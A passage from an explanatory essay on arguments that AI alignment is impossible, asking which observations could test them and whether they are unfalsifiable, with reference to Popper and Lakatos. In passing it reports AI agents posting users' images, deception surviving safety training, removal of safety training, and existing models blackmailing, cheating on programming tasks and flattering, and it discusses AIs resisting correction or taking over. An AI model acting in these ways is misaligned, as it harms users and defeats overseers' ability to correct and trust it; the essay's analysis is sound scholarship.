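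The drift was also shallow, because Han and colleagues did not change the models' parameters between rounds. The models behaved differently because their prompts contained a history of earlier rounds, so deleting that history should restore the original behaviour. Machines that had rebuilt themselves would be harder to reset. A few rounds also can't show whether the drift would continue forever or level off.

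### Observations that would tell us more

Most of the evidence so far is only slightly more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. The table lists some observations that could distinguish better between the two.

| What to observe | More probable if alignment is merely hard | More probable if it is impossible | Version it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates over several generations of models, in tests they do not recognise | Rates keep falling as capability rises | Rates stop falling or rise, whatever developers try | Construction and guarantee |
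| Repaired models after long further training on other tasks | Most repairs last | Repairs wear off, even when researchers change the method | Construction |
| The causes of serious incidents | Developers find a cause, remove it, and the behaviour does not return | The behaviour returns under unrelated training methods | Construction |
| The internal workings of models that pass every test | Researchers can reliably tell real alignment from pretence | Every method of telling them apart fails on more capable models | Certification |
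| Machinery that repairs and copies itself | Correction keeps up with harmful changes | Harmful changes build up faster than any controller can remove them | Convergence |

Measuring a failure rate requires knowing how many times a system could have failed as well as how often it did. Engadget reports that OpenAI found more than 50 cases of its agents posting users' images on photo-sharing websites. Fifty cases would be a rate of 1 per cent if there were 5,000 sessions, but one in a billion if there were 50 billion. A falling rate may not be enough either, because the number of failures can still rise. If each generation of models fails half as often as the last but is used ten times as much, the number of failures grows fivefold with each generation.

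Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs would last through extensive further training. The construction version would become more plausible if bad behaviour lasted and good behaviour did not, however people trained their models. Großmann cites two results that seem discouraging. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that deceptive behaviour could survive safety training, though they had put the deception there on purpose. Dev and colleagues found in 2026 that people can remove the safety training from open models fairly easily, but removing it deliberately is different from losing it by accident. A better test would train a repaired model on unrelated tasks for a long time and then measure the original failure again.

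The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would reliably deal with the cause. A sudden appearance would be worrying, because one model's good record would then be weak evidence about the next model. If developers could trace and remove the cause, that would favour the view that alignment is merely hard rather than impossible.

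Nobody can yet make the last observation in the table, because no self-sufficient machinery exists. Researchers could study partial versions, such as a data centre where robots do the maintenance and people supply the parts. They could measure how quickly unwanted changes appear and how quickly the system corrects them, then see whether correction falls behind as the data centre grows. This would test the premise about control, though only on a small scale and with people still able to intervene.

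Watching fully self-sufficient machinery would be more informative, but also extremely dangerous and slow. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 per cent a year, roughly the rate that would make extinction nearly certain within Landry's estimate of 500 years. People would have about a 40 per cent chance of surviving the first century. If they did, someone who initially thought this hazard and no hazard equally likely would still give the hazard a probability of about 29 per cent. A smaller constant hazard would take even longer to detect. The convergence version sets no minimum hazard, which is one reason critics doubt that any observation could count against it.

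## Why critics call the arguments unfalsifiable

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability his test for separating science from other kinds of thinking. He was struck by how much Einstein had risked by predicting that massive bodies bend light, since astronomers could have found this to be false when they checked it in 1919. Psychoanalysts, however, seemed able to explain any behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he saw this apparent strength as a weakness, because a theory that fits every possible observation predicts nothing.

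Whether an observation could contradict a claim depends largely on the claim's logical form:

- "No X exists." One X refutes this, but no finite search can prove it. Popper treated the conservation of energy as a law of this kind, because it amounts to saying that there is no perpetual motion machine.
- "Some X exists." One X proves this, but no finite search can refute it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out, someone who fails to find a unicorn in one place has not shown that there are none elsewhere.
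- "X will happen eventually." No finite wait can refute this. If someone claims that every solid melts at some temperature, and a sample stays solid at 4,000 °C, it might still melt at 5,000 °C. The claim becomes testable once it includes a maximum temperature.

Popper did not think that unfalsifiable claims were false or meaningless. He accepted that they could be enlightening, and he counted logic among them.

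### Applying the test to the five versions

The existence and construction versions have the same form as the law about perpetual motion, so building one AGI that met the target would refute both. But people would have to be able to tell that it met the target. If the target is that humanity survives for a century, they can find out by waiting a century, but no observation can show that an AGI meets a target of humanity surviving forever.

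Claims about an AI's motives are also hard to refute. Popper noted that nobody can refute the claim that all human actions are selfish, because no accepted method can rule out a hidden selfish motive behind an act of kindness. The claim that every AGI is secretly hostile has the same problem today, although better methods of interpreting neural networks could make it testable.

An argument, rather than an observation, would refute the guarantee version or the single-system form of certification. Other people could check the argument, so these versions are still open to criticism. But the guarantee version needs a fixed limit on risk. Otherwise, when someone proves that the risk is below one in a thousand, a defender can ask for one in a million. The all-systems form of certification is a mathematical claim, so proof is the right way to settle it.

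The convergence version is the most open to this charge because its only claim is that extinction becomes ever more probable over time. If people had lived safely beside self-sufficient machinery for 10,000 years, a defender could still say that the yearly risk was lower than expected. Landry's estimate of less than 500 years is easier to refute, but the convergence version could be true even if his estimate is wrong. Adding a deadline would not be quite enough, because people could survive past it by luck even if the claim were true. People would also have to agree beforehand how improbable survival must be under the claim to count as a refutation.

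### Excluding the counterexamples

Critics also complain that defenders can dismiss any safe system as not yet general or not yet self-sufficient. Such a dismissal can be fair if we can tell whether a system is general and self-sufficient without considering whether it is safe. Similarly, a black duck doesn't refute the claim that all swans are white, provided that we can tell ducks from swans by something other than colour.

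Ellen's definition of AGI passes this test because it doesn't mention harm. It also requires hard, artificial materials, so he did not need to change it to exclude an AI that moved to a biological substrate. But no existing system meets the definition, so none can be a counterexample to the convergence version, however safely it behaves. As machines take over more of their own maintenance, people could also disagree about when a system meets the definition. Defenders could prevent this by saying now how much of its own repair and manufacturing a system must do to qualify.

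Scientists protect their theories too. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path Newton's laws predicted. Two of them assumed that Newton was right and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to explain the difference, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would not have abandoned Newton. They could have said that the atmosphere had interfered with the telescope or that asteroids were hiding the planet.

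Adding an assumption to save a theory can be good science, especially if the assumption leads to a new prediction. Galle knew where to point his telescope because of the astronomers' assumption. The reply "That system is not self-sufficient yet" would be better if it came with a prediction about what will change as the system becomes more self-sufficient.

### Calling an AI misaligned after the harm

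Großmann criticizes the word "misalignment" because it can be used to explain every failure. A person's intention might be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected result or an outcome the person would have endorsed, and nobody can observe it directly. After a disaster, it is therefore easy to say that the outcome was unintended and that the AI must have been misaligned.

Großmann imagines that in 2000 an AI invented the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Human researchers actually published it in 2017. Judged by what people knew and wanted in 2000, the AI could reasonably have counted as aligned. But if Transformers eventually do severe harm to society, someone who judges by consequences could decide that the AI had been misaligned all along. No amount of good behaviour would rule this out, because the harm might come later.

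He recommends following negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. If the target were stated beforehand, a harmful accident would not by itself count as misalignment.

Großmann criticises how people use the concept of alignment, not Landry and Ellen's argument in particular. His criticism applies most clearly to anyone who concludes that every AGI is misaligned because each will eventually contribute to some harm. It is weaker if the alignment target is human survival, since it would be hard to reinterpret everyone's death.

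### Telling critics that they have misunderstood

Mitchell used India's sacred cows as an example of restraint in the debate with Ellen. Ellen replied several times that Mitchell had not followed the argument, and eventually refused to respond to more counterexamples. He said he had discussed the theory dozens of times, and that people who jumped between quick counterarguments were rarely willing to examine the reasoning.

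Ellen had a point, because Mitchell had written about the machines' motives, and selection doesn't require motives. But Ellen also called more than one of Mitchell's summaries a "great paraphrase", and Mitchell still saw no reason why control had to fail, so misunderstanding could hardly explain the whole disagreement. Counterexamples are also a good way to test a claim about every AGI, even if a particular counterexample is poor.

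This complaint is about how defenders behave, which is separate from whether their claim is falsifiable. Popper made a similar distinction about Marxism. He thought it had originally made testable predictions, and that its followers had added assumptions to protect it when those predictions failed.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Critics often direct the charge of unfalsifiability at a different claim, that AI will kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that AIs trained by methods like today's will develop alien preferences and, once powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Yudkowsky accepts that alignment is possible in principle, so this prediction could be true even if all five impossibility claims are false.

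Barnett and colleagues, who wrote the essay for the AI company Mechanize, say that a theory about how training works should make testable predictions about weaker systems, and that otherwise it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not ask for evidence from a hostile superintelligence. They object to the book's view that an AI's friendly behaviour is poor evidence of its motives, because the same reasoning would apply to anyone. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

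The cookie example is partly fair, but people have enough experience with colleagues to know that very few are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with AIs that could take over the world. The reply would be more convincing if it explained why experience with weaker AIs carries over to stronger ones.

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares cite examples of existing AIs' behaviour, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery. They say a theory of alien drives predicts this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of it is typically human and so fits a theory of human drives better. But the theory of human drives is also hard to test if any harmful act that some human has committed counts as human. To choose between the two theories, both sides would have to say beforehand which behaviour they would expect from an alien mind but not from a human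 one.

The essay also says the book's theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely, if ever, happens. If the theory does predict such plots, it is falsifiable, and the evidence counts against it. Barnett and colleagues' better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares have repeatedly described their theory as compatible with new evidence only after that evidence appeared.

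One reader replied that people can already partly align weak models and are slowly improving, but that they will still get only one critical try with an AI that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the divide between weak models and such an AI is so sharp. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't easily take over the world. If AIs spend years at a similar level of power, people can observe and correct their failures. This disagreement is partly testable, because people can see whether methods that work on one generation of AIs keep working on later ones that are better able to resist.

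### How defenders can reply

Someone with a theorem can reply that experiments are the wrong test for it. Elections can't refute Arrow's theorem, for example, and nobody calls it unscientific for that reason. But defenders of the convergence version can't reply this way, because no one has published a derivation that others can check. Until someone does, they have to rely on evidence for their premises.

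Those premises can be tested even when the conclusion cannot. For example, Sandberg's hashiness model applies only to systems that thoroughly mix information. Engineers could change one part of a machine's input at a time and measure how much of its output changes. If small changes usually had small, local effects, the model's conclusions about control would not apply to that machine.

Ellen has also said what would count against his argument. A critic would have to show that the selection pressures that endanger people are simple enough for the machinery to model, simulate and evaluate. This is more than a critic should need to show, because control can work without tracking everything, but it does leave Ellen's position open to some objections.

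Another reply is that the decisive test would be fatal. Ellen writes that there is a direct way to find out whether AGI is safe, which is to build it and see, generation by generation, whether people are dying, but he rejects it. Similarly, nobody would start a nuclear war to find out whether it would cause a worldwide famine, so researchers instead study how much smoke burning cities produce and how crops respond to less sunlight. A claim that is dangerous to test may still be true, but the danger is not evidence for it. One commentator on unfalsifiable claims suggested being suspicious when people are very confident in a claim they cannot test in practice.

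Defenders of the impossibility arguments can point out that "alignment is solvable given enough time" is unfalsifiable too. It is a claim that some working method exists, so no number of failed methods can refute it, although a theorem could.

### Laws and trends

Popper's work suggests a further objection to the convergence version. He thought that science mostly makes conditional predictions, such as "if this happens, that will follow", and that long-range prophecies are possible only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system comes close to meeting these conditions. Human society does not, so he thought revolutions could not be predicted in the same way.

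Landry and Ellen do make a conditional claim, because they say what will happen if AGI persists. But a machine economy that constantly redesigned itself would be even less stable and repetitive than human society. Popper also argued that nobody can predict future discoveries, and the premise that control must fail covers every control method that anyone, including the AGI, will ever discover. A law of nature can rule out methods nobody has thought of yet, as conservation of energy does for perpetual motion, but a trend cannot because it may reverse when conditions change.

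Selection can produce predictable trends. Doctors know that bacteria tend to become resistant to a widely used antibiotic, even though they don't know which mutation will appear next. But the trend can slow or reverse if doctors prescribe the antibiotic less. To prove that a similar tendency among machines is a law, Landry and Ellen would have to show that nothing could change the conditions that produce it.

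The same caution applies to optimists. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This is also a trend, and it may not continue in models that can resist correction.

### A version that could turn out to be false

Proponents can make the convergence version falsifiable by specifying a class of systems, a measurable drift, a rate and a date.

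| | Convergence version | Falsifiable version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Every AGI that persists | The first ten industrial sites where machines make and replace all their own parts without human help |
| Drift | Conditions become unfit for life, perhaps in ways that nobody measures | Each site releases more of certain listed poisons, although its control system has the task of keeping the amount constant |
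| Rate | None | At least 1.4 per cent a year, on average across the ten sites |
| Date | Eventually | Twenty years after each site becomes self-sufficient |

The rate comes from Landry's estimate. If a thousand times the initial amount of poison would kill everyone, emissions would have to grow steadily by about 1.4 per cent a year to reach that level within 500 years, because 1.014 to the power of 500 is roughly 1,000. After twenty years, emissions would be about 32 per cent higher. If they had risen by only 5 per cent on average by then, the falsifiable version would be false.

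This version could be proved wrong within a researcher's career, but it is a much weaker claim. It covers ten sites instead of every possible AGI, and it does not include extinction. Emissions could rise by 32 per cent in twenty years and then level off, so a successful prediction would not establish the convergence version. A failed prediction would not refute it either, because a defender could say that the drift starts slowly and speeds up later, although Landry's estimate would then need a new justification.

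The choice of poisons also leaves out most of what worries Ellen, because a test needs measurable effects. Outside inspectors could measure some effects that the control system does not, such as changes in the health of insects and soil around the site. But if none of these changed, Ellen could still say that the harm lay in something nobody had checked. To prevent this, he would have to agree to a list of measurements before the test began.

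Ellen also thinks nobody should build ten self-sufficient sites. Partly self-sufficient sites would be safer to study, but a defender could dismiss a good result from them. That would be harder if the defender had already predicted how the drift should change as sites make, for instance, 20, 50 and 80 per cent of their own parts. If the drift stayed at zero at all three levels, the prediction would be wrong, and nobody would have had to build a site that could run without people.
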